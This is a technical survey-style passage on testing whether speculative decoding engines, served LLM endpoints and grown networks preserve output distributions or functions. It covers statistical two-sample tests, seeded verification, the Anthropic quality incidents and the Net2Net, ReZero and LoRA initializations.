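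Zhang, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding*, found that two published programs, BSP and DSD, got this wrong while reporting competitive speeds. The team compared greedy outputs with ordinary decoding of one text at a time. They recorded how many outputs matched exactly, and what share of the tokens came before the first difference. These are the results for the model Vicuna-7B in batches of four, with the team's corrected program EQSPEC for comparison:

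| Program | Exact matches | Tokens before the first difference |
|---|---|---|
| DSD | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| BSP | 0.2% | 31.3% |
| EQSPEC | 92.1% | 98.6% |

The last column helps to locate a fault. DSD went wrong almost immediately. It misaligned the batch and also drew the bonus token from the draft model instead of the target model. BSP usually began correctly and then deteriorated, because rejected tokens stayed in its cache and its position numbers drifted. In one example it just repeated the word "not". Both programs also failed with a single text, so misalignment between texts was not their only problem. Zhang and colleagues warn that ROUGE, a common measure of word overlap, can still give such output a reasonable score.

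In exact arithmetic, a batched speculative decoding program provably reproduces ordinary greedy decoding if it meets four conditions. All padded texts must have the same length, position numbers must count only real tokens, each cache entry must be the one the target model computed for the token at that position, and the bonus token must come from the target model.

Two programs built to meet these conditions matched ordinary decoding on 90.8% to 97.3% of outputs across three model families. The team that built them attributes the remaining differences to rounding. As a control, the team ran 80 prompts through another program, vLLM, on an H100. With batch-invariant kernels, all 80 outputs matched when vLLM used batching and speculation together. With ordinary kernels, 62 matched with speculation and 66 without it. Rounding can therefore cause this many mismatches, but the control does not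 show that it caused all of those in the team's own programs.

### Processors that receive the wrong tokens

Even with correct logits, an engine can draw from the wrong distribution. Most engines let users attach logits processors, which change the scores before sampling to forbid certain tokens, enforce a minimum length or add a hidden watermark. As with temperature, p then stands for the processed distribution. Many processors depend on the preceding text, which differs between the positions in a verification pass, so the engine must apply them at each position using the text that precedes it.

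Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe the processor-prefix contract in *Testing Processor Contracts in Speculative Decoding Engines*. At each position, the engine must give the processor exactly the tokens before that position. If the processor keeps an internal state, that state must be equivalent to the one it would have had in ordinary decoding.

They also prove a composition lemma, which states when the parts of an engine together preserve the output distribution. It applies to methods such as prompt lookup, where the text so far completely determines the proposals. Speculation leaves the distribution of returned outputs unchanged if

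- the engine applies the acceptance rule correctly and uses a fresh random number at each position, on which no earlier decision depends;
- it uses the same processed probabilities at each position as ordinary decoding would after the same tokens;
- it applies the stopping rule before every token and discards anything it computed beyond a stop;
- it returns the finished text in the same form as usual.

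The proof proceeds token by token, like the basic proof for speculative sampling. An engine reaches a position within a block only after accepting all the proposals before it, so the tokens before that position are exactly the text written so far. The second condition then guarantees the right probabilities, and the first guarantees that the new token follows them.

An engine can break these conditions and still produce the right output distribution. For example, if A and B should be equally likely, an engine could toss a coin to choose between a distribution that always gives A and one that always gives B. This violates the second condition, but A and B still appear equally often. Ding and colleagues therefore measured outputs as well as inspecting what the processors received.

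They distinguish four classes of fault:

| Class | What goes wrong | Example or consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Context | A processor reads too many or too few tokens | llama-cpp-python passes it proposals that the model has not yet verified |
| State | A processor keeps changes from calls that ordinary decoding would not make | Guidance and watermarking in Transformers |
| Stopping | The engine checks for a stop once per block instead of once per token | Transformers continued past a stop string that was completed inside a block |
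| Records | The engine reports wrong probabilities for its tokens | The text is unaffected, but importance sampling in reinforcement learning would use the wrong values |

Most of the tests used tiny random networks with 7 to 10 possible tokens and outputs of at most four tokens, so the team could calculate the probability of every output. For each configuration, they drew 200,000 outputs with speculation and 200,000 without. Plain sampling passed in all five control configurations, and the serious failures appeared only when the team switched on particular features.

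In llama-cpp-python, speculative decoding could end a text before it reached the required minimum length. For example, if the minimum is three tokens and the engine has written two, the processor that enforces the minimum should forbid the end-of-text token at the next position. Instead, it counts unverified proposals toward the minimum and allows the token. This error changed the probability of some set of outputs by at least 14 percentage points. With a test processor that allowed different tokens at odd and even positions, speculative decoding produced a forbidden token in about 12% of outputs, while ordinary decoding never did.

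The fault in Transformers affects processors that keep an internal state. Before verification, the engine filters the proposals by calling the processors on them with placeholder scores. These calls update the processors' state, and the engine does not reverse the updates if the model later rejects the proposals. Removing the rejected tokens from the model's cache does not undo the updates, because the processors' state is stored elsewhere. With a watermark, the fault changed the probability of some set of outputs by at least 64 percentage points.

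The team confirmed both causes by repairing the engines and drawing new samples. After the repairs, the differences on the chosen events were at most 0.32 percentage points.

Such a test can pass even when no speculation takes place. In one configuration, the drafting method proposed no tokens, so the outputs agreed, and Ding and colleagues counted the result as inconclusive.

#### A 60-point difference for one prompt

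The state fault also appeared in a trained model, SmolLM2-135M-Instruct. The test used guidance, which runs the model a second time with little of the prompt and moves the scores away from that run's scores to give the prompt more influence. For a repetitive prompt about Paris, the second run should have started with only the word "is", but earlier calls on the proposals had changed its starting text to "is the capital is".

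From a pilot experiment, Ding and colleagues chose a set of 1,021 tokens and then measured how often the first token of a new output belonged to it. Each version answered 1,024 requests:

| Version | First token in the chosen set |
|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 80.4% |
| Prompt lookup | 14.2% |
| Prompt lookup, with guidance recalculated from the correct text | 81.3% |

The observed difference between ordinary decoding and prompt lookup is 66.2 percentage points. With 95% confidence, the true difference is at least 60.26 points, and so is the total variation distance between the complete output distributions. Rounding cannot explain this gap, because the model ran in fp32 and the measured rounding differences in the first token's distribution were about 0.000002.

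The figure does not measure how common or severe the fault is in normal use, because the model is very small and the team selected the prompt and the set of tokens after the pilot had shown a large effect. Across the pilot's four deliberately repetitive prompts, the distance for the first token ranged from 4% to 66%.

### When rounding is a good explanation

Developers often dismiss mismatches as harmless rounding. In *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) compared 100 greedy outputs from each of three models with the outputs of ordinary decoding. Between 90% and 96% matched, and they attributed the rest to bf16 rounding where the top two logits differ by less than about 0.01. That explanation may well be right, but they report neither the margins at the mismatches nor a run in fp32. They also omitted their largest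 model because it inherits the same lossless guarantee, but that guarantee applies to the algorithm, and the comparison was supposed to check whether the program follows the algorithm.

The explanation is convincing when the reference output repeats exactly, every first difference occurs at a near tie, and the differences disappear in fp32 or with kernels that always add in the same order. Fares and colleagues report both near ties and a match in fp32, but they add that their results are "not a proof that every implementation path is correct".

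Changing the drafting method also helps identify why outputs diverge. In *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026), 161 of 2,700 fp16 outputs differed from ordinary decoding, but they first diverged at only 47 distinct points. The same prompt diverged at the same position and to the same token whichever drafting method was used. The margin at these points was at most 0.023, against a median of 3.0 over all positions. A fault in handling particular proposals would probably have produced a less regular pattern.

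Finding mismatches only at near ties is weak evidence that an engine is working correctly, because any small disturbance changes near ties first. A slightly wrong cache entry or a calculation accidentally run in low precision could produce many mismatches with small margins. *SpecPilot* (2026) notes that low-precision verification can also change tokens far from a tie. The number of mismatches therefore matters too. Khan and Kumar R found that speculation changed fewer outputs than ordinary padding did.

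A test that removes rounding differences can also hide a bug. *SpecFold* (2026) applies speculation to diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text together, and checks several possible continuations in one batch. Processing the continuations one at a time returned the benchmark scores to those of ordinary decoding, and the paper concludes from this that the verification logic had no error. But separate processing would also hide a fault in how the program combines continuations into a batch, and different texts can receive the same score.

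Deterministic modes don't always make an engine's output with speculation match its output without it. Zhang and colleagues compared the two in SGLang. Deterministic mode raised exact matches from 69.8% to 85.0% for Vicuna, which they take as confirmation that most differences came from rounding. For Qwen3, matches rose only from 47.7% to 50.6%. The remaining mismatches, about half of the outputs, could come from rounding that the mode does not control or from a fault, and the match rates are not enough to tell which.

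Overall match rates can also hide rare faults. The stop-string fault in Transformers visibly affected about 0.6% of outputs in Ding and colleagues' test. If rounding already changes 5% of outputs, nobody would notice another 0.6% in the total, but anyone who read the affected outputs would see text after the stop string. Developers should therefore examine mismatches individually instead of assuming they all have the same cause.

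Greedy tests, even in fp32, do not exercise the random acceptance step or the drawing of replacements from the residual distribution, and with default settings they may not call any processors. Sampled outputs differ from run to run, so a check of this code has to compare distributions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) uses speculative decoding as a test case with a known answer, because in theory it does not change the output distribution. A judge first compares two sets of outputs from the unmodified model. If it finds no difference between them but does find one for the speculative outputs, the fault lies in the implementation. Ding and colleagues report that this approach found two defects.

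## Testing from samples whether two output distributions are equal

To check whether a change has preserved the output distribution, one can collect outputs from the reference and the changed system and test whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. Statisticians call this the two-sample problem. It is hard for language models because they have so many possible outputs. Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows more than 16 billion two-token texts. A few hundred longer outputs may not contain the same text twice, so counting how often each text occurs does not help.

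A test reduces the two samples to a single number that tends to be larger when the distributions differ. The p-value is the probability of getting a number at least that large if the distributions are equal. The tester sets a threshold in advance, often 0.05, and reports a difference if the p-value is lower. With a threshold of 0.05, about 5% of tests on equal distributions give a false alarm. The test's power is the probability that it reports a difference when there is one.

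### Why finding no difference is not enough

Suppose a change lowers the share of tasks that a model solves from 50% to 47%. With 200 tasks per version and a significance threshold of 0.05, a standard test would detect this drop about 9% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 4,400 tasks per version. With 200 tasks, the result will usually not be significant, whether or not the change caused this drop.

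Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test starts by assuming that the systems differ. The tester first chooses the largest difference that would not matter, say 2 percentage points, and declares the systems equivalent only if the data rule out anything larger. In the usual procedure, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely between −2 and +2 points. With 200 tasks per version, the interval extends about 8 points to either side of the measured difference, so even identical scores would not establish equivalence. More data can narrow the interval, but no sample can show that the difference is exactly zero.

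The same applies to rare events. Suppose 1,000 independently sampled outputs contain no forbidden symbol. If the true rate is r, the probability of this is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% at

```
r = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003
```

The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate of bad outputs is below about 0.3%, but that still allows up to about 3,000 per million. Lowering the limit to 0.01% takes about 30,000 outputs without a bad one.

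These limits hold only for prompts like the ones in the test. If a fault affects one prompt in 10,000, a random selection of 25 prompts has a 99.75% chance of missing every affected prompt, and drawing more outputs for the same 25 doesn't change that. The processor faults in speculative decoding engines are similar, because they appear only when someone uses the relevant feature.

### Comparing answers position by position

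In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) use two-sample tests to audit companies that offer open-weight models through an API, which accepts prompts and returns text. They look for changes such as quantization, which means storing the weights with fewer bits.

The tester needs only text, from the API and from a trusted copy of the model. The test measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. Statisticians call such a measure a string kernel, which has nothing to do with GPU kernels. The test then computes a distance known as the maximum mean discrepancy:

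```
distance =   average similarity within the reference's answers
           + average similarity within the API's answers
           − 2 × average similarity between the two sets
```

Suppose all answers are one token long, the reference answers A or B with equal probability, and the API always answers A. The distance is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the API also answered A or B with equal probability, the distance would be 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. To get a p-value, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and find the fraction of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the original.

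In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models, at a false alarm rate of 5%. It was much weaker at telling fp16 from fp32. It detected further training on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the training data were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

Comparing answers position by position can miss differences between two distributions. Suppose one system writes AA or BB and the other writes AB or BA, each with equal probability. Each position contains A half the time in both systems, so the expected distance is zero even though they never produce the same text. A test that counts only identical answers would separate them, but it needs far more samples when answers are long.

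#### An audit of 31 endpoints

Gao and colleagues applied the test in summer 2024 to 31 endpoints, each a Llama model offered by one of nine providers. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the fp32 and fp16 versions of Meta's weights. The test flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5-Turbo, an entirely different model.

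The choice of prompts affected the verdict. The Llama-3.1 8B endpoint of Fireworks passed with Wikipedia prompts but failed with programming tasks and general instructions. A pass could also be misleading. Together.ai disclosed that it used quantization, yet its endpoints passed every test, so either the tested endpoints were not quantized or the test missed it. (Liang co-founded Together.ai. The paper states that the team did not share results with any provider before publication.)

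The test can detect that two output distributions differ, but it can't identify the cause or determine whether the answers are worse. On the programming tasks, the distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy.

### Ranking one answer per prompt

A dishonest provider could recognise an audit by its unusual or repeated prompts and answer those with the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a test that works with ordinary user prompts and sends each one to the API only once. The tester does, however, need a local copy of the claimed model, with access to its logits.

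1. For each prompt, the tester gets one answer from the API and many from the local model.
2. The local model ranks each token of an answer among all possible next tokens. The answer's score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so an answer made up entirely of top-ranked tokens scores 0.
3. The tester computes the share of local answers that score lower than the API's answer, and breaks ties at random.

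If the API's answer scores higher than 37 of 100 local answers, for instance, the share is 0.37. When both models are the same, the shares from many prompts spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the API's model picks low-ranked tokens more often than the local one, the shares shift towards 1. A standard statistical test then measures how uneven the spread is.

For the same number of API calls, this test had more power than the string test in every setting that Zhu and colleagues tried, including quantization, further training, a hidden prompt that disabled safety behaviour, and a completely different model. It also had more power when the provider used a quantized model for only some of the answers.

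An even spread does not prove that the models are equal, because many different answers can have the same score. Deviations can also cancel out when prompts are pooled. For example, the shares can look spread evenly overall if they lie below 0.5 for half the prompts and above 0.5 for the other half.

*API-TAIL* (2026) scores the API's answers under the claimed model, so the tester doesn't have to generate reference answers for each prompt. It first fits the temperature to the answers, which should keep a different temperature setting from being mistaken for a different model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) needs only text from the API. It identifies models by the distribution of their one-token answers, using biases such as a preference for certain numbers when asked for a random one.

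### Fixing the seed

The randomness of sampling makes small changes to a model hard to see. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, remove most of it by having the provider and the verifier use the same seed. Their main method, Token-DiFR, suits engines such as vLLM, which choose the token with the highest value of

```
logit + temperature × noise
```

The seed determines the noise for every possible token, and the noise is distributed so that each token is chosen with its correct probability. The verifier runs the prompt and the provider's answer through a trusted copy of the model in one pass, adds the same noise, and finds the token with the highest resulting value at each position. The score is that value minus the value of the token the provider returned, so it is zero if the two tokens are the same.

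For example, suppose tokens A and B have logits of 2.0 and 1.5 and noise of 0.1 and 0.9, and the temperature is 1. Adding the noise to the logits gives 2.1 for A and 2.4 for B, so the verifier chooses B. If the provider returned A, the score is the difference, 0.3, which is too large to be explained by rounding differences of a few hundredths. TAO also recomputes a provider's work, but it compares the results of individual operations instead of tokens.

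More than 98% of tokens from correct providers matched exactly. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Storing only the KV cache in 8 bits had a smaller effect and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

The threshold depends on how much correct systems vary, so Karvonen and colleagues calibrated it on several types and numbers of GPUs. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this variation hid two faults from the standard score: a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, and a simulated bug that picked 1% of tokens at random from the top two. Giving more weight to rare large gaps restored detection. The team also had to decide what counted as correct, and they left Hugging Face's implementation of this model out of the main calibration because it differed from vLLM's about as much as an 8-bit KV cache did.

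Token-DiFR tests a stricter claim than equality of distributions. It could flag a provider that uses ordinary speculative sampling, which produces the correct output distribution but often different tokens for the same seed.

Customers who can't set a seed can test greedy answers, but this doesn't check the random sampling code. They can also use the average negative log probability of the returned tokens, which takes 5 to 10 times as many samples for some faults and is easy to fool. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted a quantized model's temperature until its average matched the reference, this measure did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still worked.

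| Test | What the tester needs | What it detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' string test | Several answers per prompt from the API and from a trusted copy | Quantization, watermarks, further training, other models |
| Zhu and colleagues' rank test | One answer per prompt from the API; many answers and the logits from a trusted copy | Quantization, further training, a hidden prompt, other models |
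| Token-DiFR | Answers with a known seed and sampling settings; the logits from a trusted copy | Quantization, wrong seeds, and many wrong temperatures and sampling bugs |

Karvonen and colleagues also present Activation-DiFR, which compares compressed intermediate values and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization. However, the provider has to modify its engine to record these values, and the method does not check how the tokens were sampled.

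### Two tests of speculative sampling

Speculative sampling is a useful case for such tests because the correct result is known from a theorem. Chordiya (2026), in *Lossless but Not Free*, tested a new implementation in three stages. The first stage ran the acceptance rule in isolation, 50,000 times for each of four artificial pairs of distributions, and gave p-values between 0.225 and 0.978.

In the second stage, Chordiya ran the complete program with small artificial models and compared how often each token appeared with and without speculation. The p-value was 0.029, so the program passed at Chordiya's threshold of 0.01 but would have failed at the common threshold of 0.05. This is only weak evidence of a fault, because a correct program has about a 16% chance of producing at least one p-value this low in the six tests Chordiya ran. It is not evidence of equality either. Repeating the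 test with new seeds would be more informative, because a real fault of this size would probably produce another low value.

The third stage compared about 9,200 tokens per method from real models and gave a p-value of 0.976. A p-value, even a high one, does not measure how similar two distributions are. The calculation also treats the tokens as independent, although tokens in the same text depend on one another and both methods answered the same prompts. Because it only counts tokens, it would miss a fault that put the right tokens in the wrong order, as in the AA and AB example.

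#### A judge of quality

*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, by Jerry Kaplan, tests whether these optimizations make a model's answers worse. The unmodified model answered each of 220 prompts twice, and each modified version answered each prompt once. A language model rated every answer from 1 to 7 without being told which system wrote it. For each prompt, a modified version's score is its answer's rating minus the average rating of the unmodified model's two answers.

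Strict speculative sampling should score zero on average, and the two defects that Kaplan found with it during development would otherwise have looked like effects on quality. Kaplan chose 0.3 points as the equivalence bound before the main run, which gave these average differences, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Second reference answer minus the first | −0.05 (−0.18 to +0.08) | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.25) |
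| Strict speculative sampling | +0.05 (−0.06 to +0.16) | −0.14 (−0.27 to −0.01) |
| Speculative sampling with lenience 0.2 | −0.02 (−0.14 to +0.10) | −0.10 (−0.23 to +0.03) |
| 4-bit quantization | +0.01 (−0.10 to +0.12) | −0.10 (−0.24 to +0.04) |
| 3-bit quantization | −0.70 (−0.85 to −0.55) | −1.84 (−2.08 to −1.60) |

On Llama, strict speculative sampling was significantly worse than the reference and also equivalent to it within the chosen bound. Both can be true because a difference can be real but too small to matter. Most of the loss came from hard problems, where the answers averaged 1,185 tokens instead of 874. Kaplan tested whether rounding was responsible by letting the unmodified model draft for itself. The result on the hard problems was −0.16, but the interval, from −0.56 to +0.24, is too wide to tell, so the cause remains unknown.

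The judge also rated 4-bit quantization equivalent to the reference on Llama-3.1-8B. The string test of Gao and colleagues had high power against the same 4-bit format in experiments on five models, including this one. The distribution can therefore change detectably while the judged quality stays about the same, so a quality test cannot show that the distribution is preserved. The result of a quality test also depends on the prompts. On Qwen, 3-bit quantization lowered the score by 0.09 points on simple arithmetic problems and by 1.11 on harder ones.

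### Benchmark scores as evidence

Developers often use benchmark scores to support claims that two computations are equivalent. Chen and colleagues compared ordinary and speculative sampling on HumanEval, using 16,400 answers to its 164 programming problems. Ordinary sampling scored 45.1% and speculative sampling 47.0%. They called this parity and took it as empirical confirmation that the draft model was not biasing the results.

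They gave no margin of error, and its size depends on what the percentages measure. The percentages may be shares of problems solved, since they correspond to 74 and 77 of the 164 problems. In that case, if the outcomes are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +13 points, so the comparison could miss a serious fault. If the percentages are instead averages over all 16,400 answers, the 1.9-point gap is more than three standard errors, which would be evidence that the distributions differ. Neither reading supports the claim that the distributions are equal.

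Kaplan's reference runs show how much a score can vary by chance. The unmodified Qwen model solved 19 of 27 mathematics problems in its first set of answers and 15 in its second, a fall of 15 percentage points without any change to the model or the program.

Even identical scores with tiny margins of error would leave most of the distribution unchecked, because many different programs can count as correct.

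### Faults that Anthropic's evaluations missed

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models reported worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) states that this first looked like normal variation but had three separate causes. According to Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), one bug affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September and became more frequent in the last week. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 from 26 August to 5 September.

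Anthropic had not meant to change the models' behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues write that one of the bugs prevented the most likely tokens from being sampled. The symptoms they list include Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts and obvious syntax errors in code.

Anthropic wrote in its postmortem, excerpted in Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". One reason was that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. An evaluation that scores only the final result can therefore give full marks to an answer containing a token the model should almost never have produced. Comparing individual tokens with a reference is better suited to detecting such a fault.

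Anthropic also served Claude on three kinds of hardware, each needing its own optimisations. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the problems occurred, and the company said detailed user reports helped it find the bugs.

Deliberate changes caused a similar problem in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces complaints about its coding tool to three such changes: a different default for how much the model reasons, a caching optimisation that dropped earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write less. InfoQ (2026) reports that weeks of internal testing showed no sign of harm from the instruction before its release on 16 April. Broader tests during the investigation found a 3% drop in quality for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

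## Functions that are equal only at initialization

In the comparisons so far, both programs were meant to run the same network. Engineers also build networks that differ on purpose and give the same outputs only until training starts. For example, a team may want to enlarge a model it has already trained. It can add parts that have no effect at first, so that the larger model starts with the smaller one's outputs and training can improve on them. Added layers with random weights would distort the signals that pass through them, and the larger model would have to relearn much of what the smaller one could already do.

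In *Net2Net*, Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015) call a change function-preserving when the larger network computes the same function as the old one at initialization. The larger network therefore skips the period of poor performance, and any later improvement is also an improvement on the old model. Training can adjust all the weights from the start, whereas some earlier methods froze the old units to protect them from the new units' random signals.

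### Adding parts without changing the output

Widening adds units to a layer. Net2Net copies existing units together with their incoming weights, and divides the outgoing weights by the number of copies. Let W₁[k, j] be the weight from input k to unit j, and W₂[j, h] the weight from unit j to output h. If unit j in the wider layer is a copy of the old unit g(j), and c units in total come from that old unit, the new weights are

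```
incoming:   U₁[k, j] = W₁[k, g(j)]
outgoing:   U₂[j, h] = W₂[g(j), h] / c
```

For example, a unit with an output of 3 and an outgoing weight of 4 contributes 12 to the next layer. Two copies with outgoing weights of 2 contribute 6 each, which adds up to the same 12.

Deepening replaces a layer φ(Wh) with two layers, φ(Uφ(Wh)), where U starts as the identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged. The activation function φ now acts twice, so the initial output stays the same only if φ(φ(v)) = φ(v), a property that *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024) calls idempotence. ReLU has this property because it changes only negative numbers, and its output has none. The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−v)) does not, since it turns 0 into 0.5 and 0.5 into about 0.62.

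Most large networks now have residual connections, which means that each block adds its result to its input and passes on x + F(x). A new block whose result is zero therefore leaves the signal unchanged, whatever activation function it contains. One way to get a zero is to set the last weight matrix in the block to zero. Another comes from Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *ReZero is All You Need*, who multiply the result by a trainable number α, called a gate:

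```
x + α · F(x),   with α = 0 at the start
```

They used the gate to train deep networks from scratch rather than to enlarge trained ones. In their simplest example, each of L layers has a single weight w, and the network multiplies its input by (1 + αw)^L. With w = 1 and 20 layers, an ordinary residual network (α = 1) magnifies the input about a million times, while a network with α = 0 leaves it unchanged.

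Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, serves a different purpose. It adapts a trained model to a new task while changing few numbers. The trained matrix W₀ stays fixed, and LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

```
W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA
```

Here α is a fixed constant, not a gate. If W₀ has m rows and n columns, B is m × r and A is r × n, with r much smaller than m and n. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In the standard version, as *AILoRA* (2025) describes it, B starts at zero and A at random values, so BA is zero and the adapted model starts out identical to the original.

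### How one training step separates equal functions

The functions f(x) = wx, with w = 2, and g(x) = uvx, with u = 1 and v = 2, both double their input. Suppose we train each for one gradient descent step on the example x = 1 with target 1, using half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1. Both outputs are 2, so both errors are 1. For f, the gradient for w is 1, so the step lowers w to 1.9. For g, the gradient for u is the error times v, which is 2, and the gradient for v is the error times u, which is 1, so the step gives u = 0.8 and v = 1.9. After the step, f multiplies its input by 1.9 and g multiplies it by 0.8 × 1.9 = 1.52.

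For an error e and learning rate η, with x = 1, the product uv changes by

```
−η · e · (u² + v²) + η² · e² · uv
```

In the example this is −0.5 + 0.02 = −0.48. The second function learns almost as if its learning rate were u² + v² = 5 times higher. Dividing the learning rate by 5 doesn't restore equality, because the result is then 1.9008 instead of 1.9, and u² + v² changes with every step. The starting values of u and v also matter, even when their product is the same. If both start at √2, their product is again 2, but one step at the original rate takes it to 1.62 instead of 1.52.

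Other training algorithms separate the functions by different amounts. Adam, on which AdamW is based, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. On the first step, the average and the estimate are equal in size, so every weight moves by about the learning rate. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so it shrinks a product of two weights twice.

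| Update | wx | uvx |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.9 | 0.8 × 1.9 = 1.52 |
| First step of Adam | 1.9 | 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71 |
| Weight decay of 1%, without a gradient | 1.98 | 0.99 × 1.98 = 1.9602 |

Adam's running averages cause a further difference when a team enlarges a trained model, because only the old weights have past gradients to average. If an old weight's gradients have typically been 10 in size but averaged only 1 because most of them cancelled, Adam moves it by about a tenth of the learning rate. Adam moves a new weight by the full learning rate on its first step. If the team instead discards all the averages, training continues differently even when the network is unchanged.

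A widened layer shows the same effects. Suppose the loss rises by 1 whenever the sum that the next layer receives rises by 1. In the earlier example, gradient descent lowers the single outgoing weight from 4 to 3.7. The two copies each have the same output as the original unit, and so the same gradient, so their weights each fall from 2 to 1.7, for a total of 3.4. With dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, the networks differ even before the first update. The single unit contributes either 12 or 0, while the two copies together can contribute 12, 6 or 0.

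Exact copies also receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and widening the layer has no benefit. Chen and colleagues therefore add a little noise to the copies' weights, unless dropout or something similar already makes the copies diverge. With the noise, the new network only approximates the old function, but its extra units can learn different features.

### Which weights can move first

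LoRA can learn with one factor at zero but not with both. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the complete matrix W. By the chain rule,

```
gradient for B = (α/r) · G · Aᵀ
gradient for A = (α/r) · Bᵀ · G
```

If B is zero and A is not, the gradient for A is zero but the gradient for B generally isn't. The first step therefore changes only B, and from the second step on, A can change too. If both are zero, both gradients are zero, so no step changes either matrix. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024) describe this starting point as a saddle point in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics*.

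With single numbers in place of the matrices, the function is (2 + ba)x, and the training example from above gives these outputs:

| Start | Output before training | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.808 |
| a = 0, b = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A gated block behaves like LoRA with one factor initialized to zero. The gradients of the weights inside F contain the factor α, so they are zero at first, while the gate α can change. If the last matrix of the block is zero instead, that matrix changes first, and the gradients of the weights before it are zero until it does.

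One can also start A at zero and B at random values. Both versions begin as exactly the original model, but Hayou and colleagues found that they train differently. In experiments on language models, starting B at zero gave better results on average, probably because it tolerates larger learning rates. *Beyond Zero Initialization* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a later theoretical analysis, suggests that for a model of width n trained with Adam, the suitable learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if B starts at zero and 1/n if A does.

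Residual networks offer more examples. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IDInit*, studied blocks that compute X + W₂W₁X with W₂ at zero. The choice of W₁ has no effect on the starting function, but on CIFAR-10 the networks converged better when W₁ resembled an identity matrix than when it was random. Bachlechner and colleagues compared three methods that start residual branches at zero, using ResNet-56 on the same data:

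| Method | Validation error | Passes through the data to reach 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 6.27% | 20 |
| Zero scale in the normalization layer | 7.84% | 39 |
| FixUp, which does without batch normalization | 7.26% | 13 |
| ReZero | 6.58% | 15 |

The methods also differ in other respects, such as normalization, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the starting weights. It shows that training can be faster or slower with a zero start. None of the three lowered the final error here, but ReZero lowered it from 6.24% to 5.93% in a 110-layer network.

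### Changes that stay equal at every step

The functions wx and uvx agree only as long as w equals uv. Two programs can instead use the same weights and compute the same function for every value of those weights. Their gradients then agree too, because the loss depends on the weights in the same way. If they also have the same optimizer state and update rule, they make the same update and begin the next step with equal weights. By the same reasoning at each step, their weights stay equal for the whole run.

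Splitting a batch across devices is a change of this kind. If four examples have gradients of 1, 3, 5 and 7, one device computes a mean of 4. Two devices with two examples each compute means of 2 and 6, whose average is also 4. If the devices have different numbers of examples, their means must be weighted by those numbers, as with gradient accumulation. The results also differ if a layer's output for one example depends on the others in the batch, as happens with batch normalization when each device uses only its own examples.

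A proof that covers one training step for arbitrary weights also covers every later step, but only in exact arithmetic, because training can magnify rounding differences.

A proof that a grown network equals its predecessor at initialization can't be extended in this way. It holds for one setting of the new weights, which the first update changes.

### What a check before the first update can find

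Checking a function-preserving change takes one forward pass through each network on the same inputs, with dropout and added noise switched off. The outputs should agree apart from rounding error. This quick check can find errors in loading weights, such as a transposed matrix or two layers in the wrong order, before a long training run starts.

The check also finds wiring errors in copied parts. If a program copies units without dividing their outgoing weights, the copies contribute too much. Chen and colleagues give a less obvious example from batch normalization, which has a trainable scale for each unit. A widening program must copy this scale from the same unit as the weights. Otherwise the new unit combines the weights of one old unit with the scale of another and matches neither. When a program deepens a network with batch normalization, it must set the new layer's scale and offset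 to undo the normalization. This requires first running training data through the network to measure the activations.

However, errors in a branch that starts at zero can go unnoticed at initialization. While BA is zero, a LoRA adapter gives the right output even if it is attached to the wrong matrix of the same shape, or if α/r is ten times too large. To find such errors, one can temporarily give B known nonzero values and compare the result with a separate calculation of W₀ + (α/r)BA.

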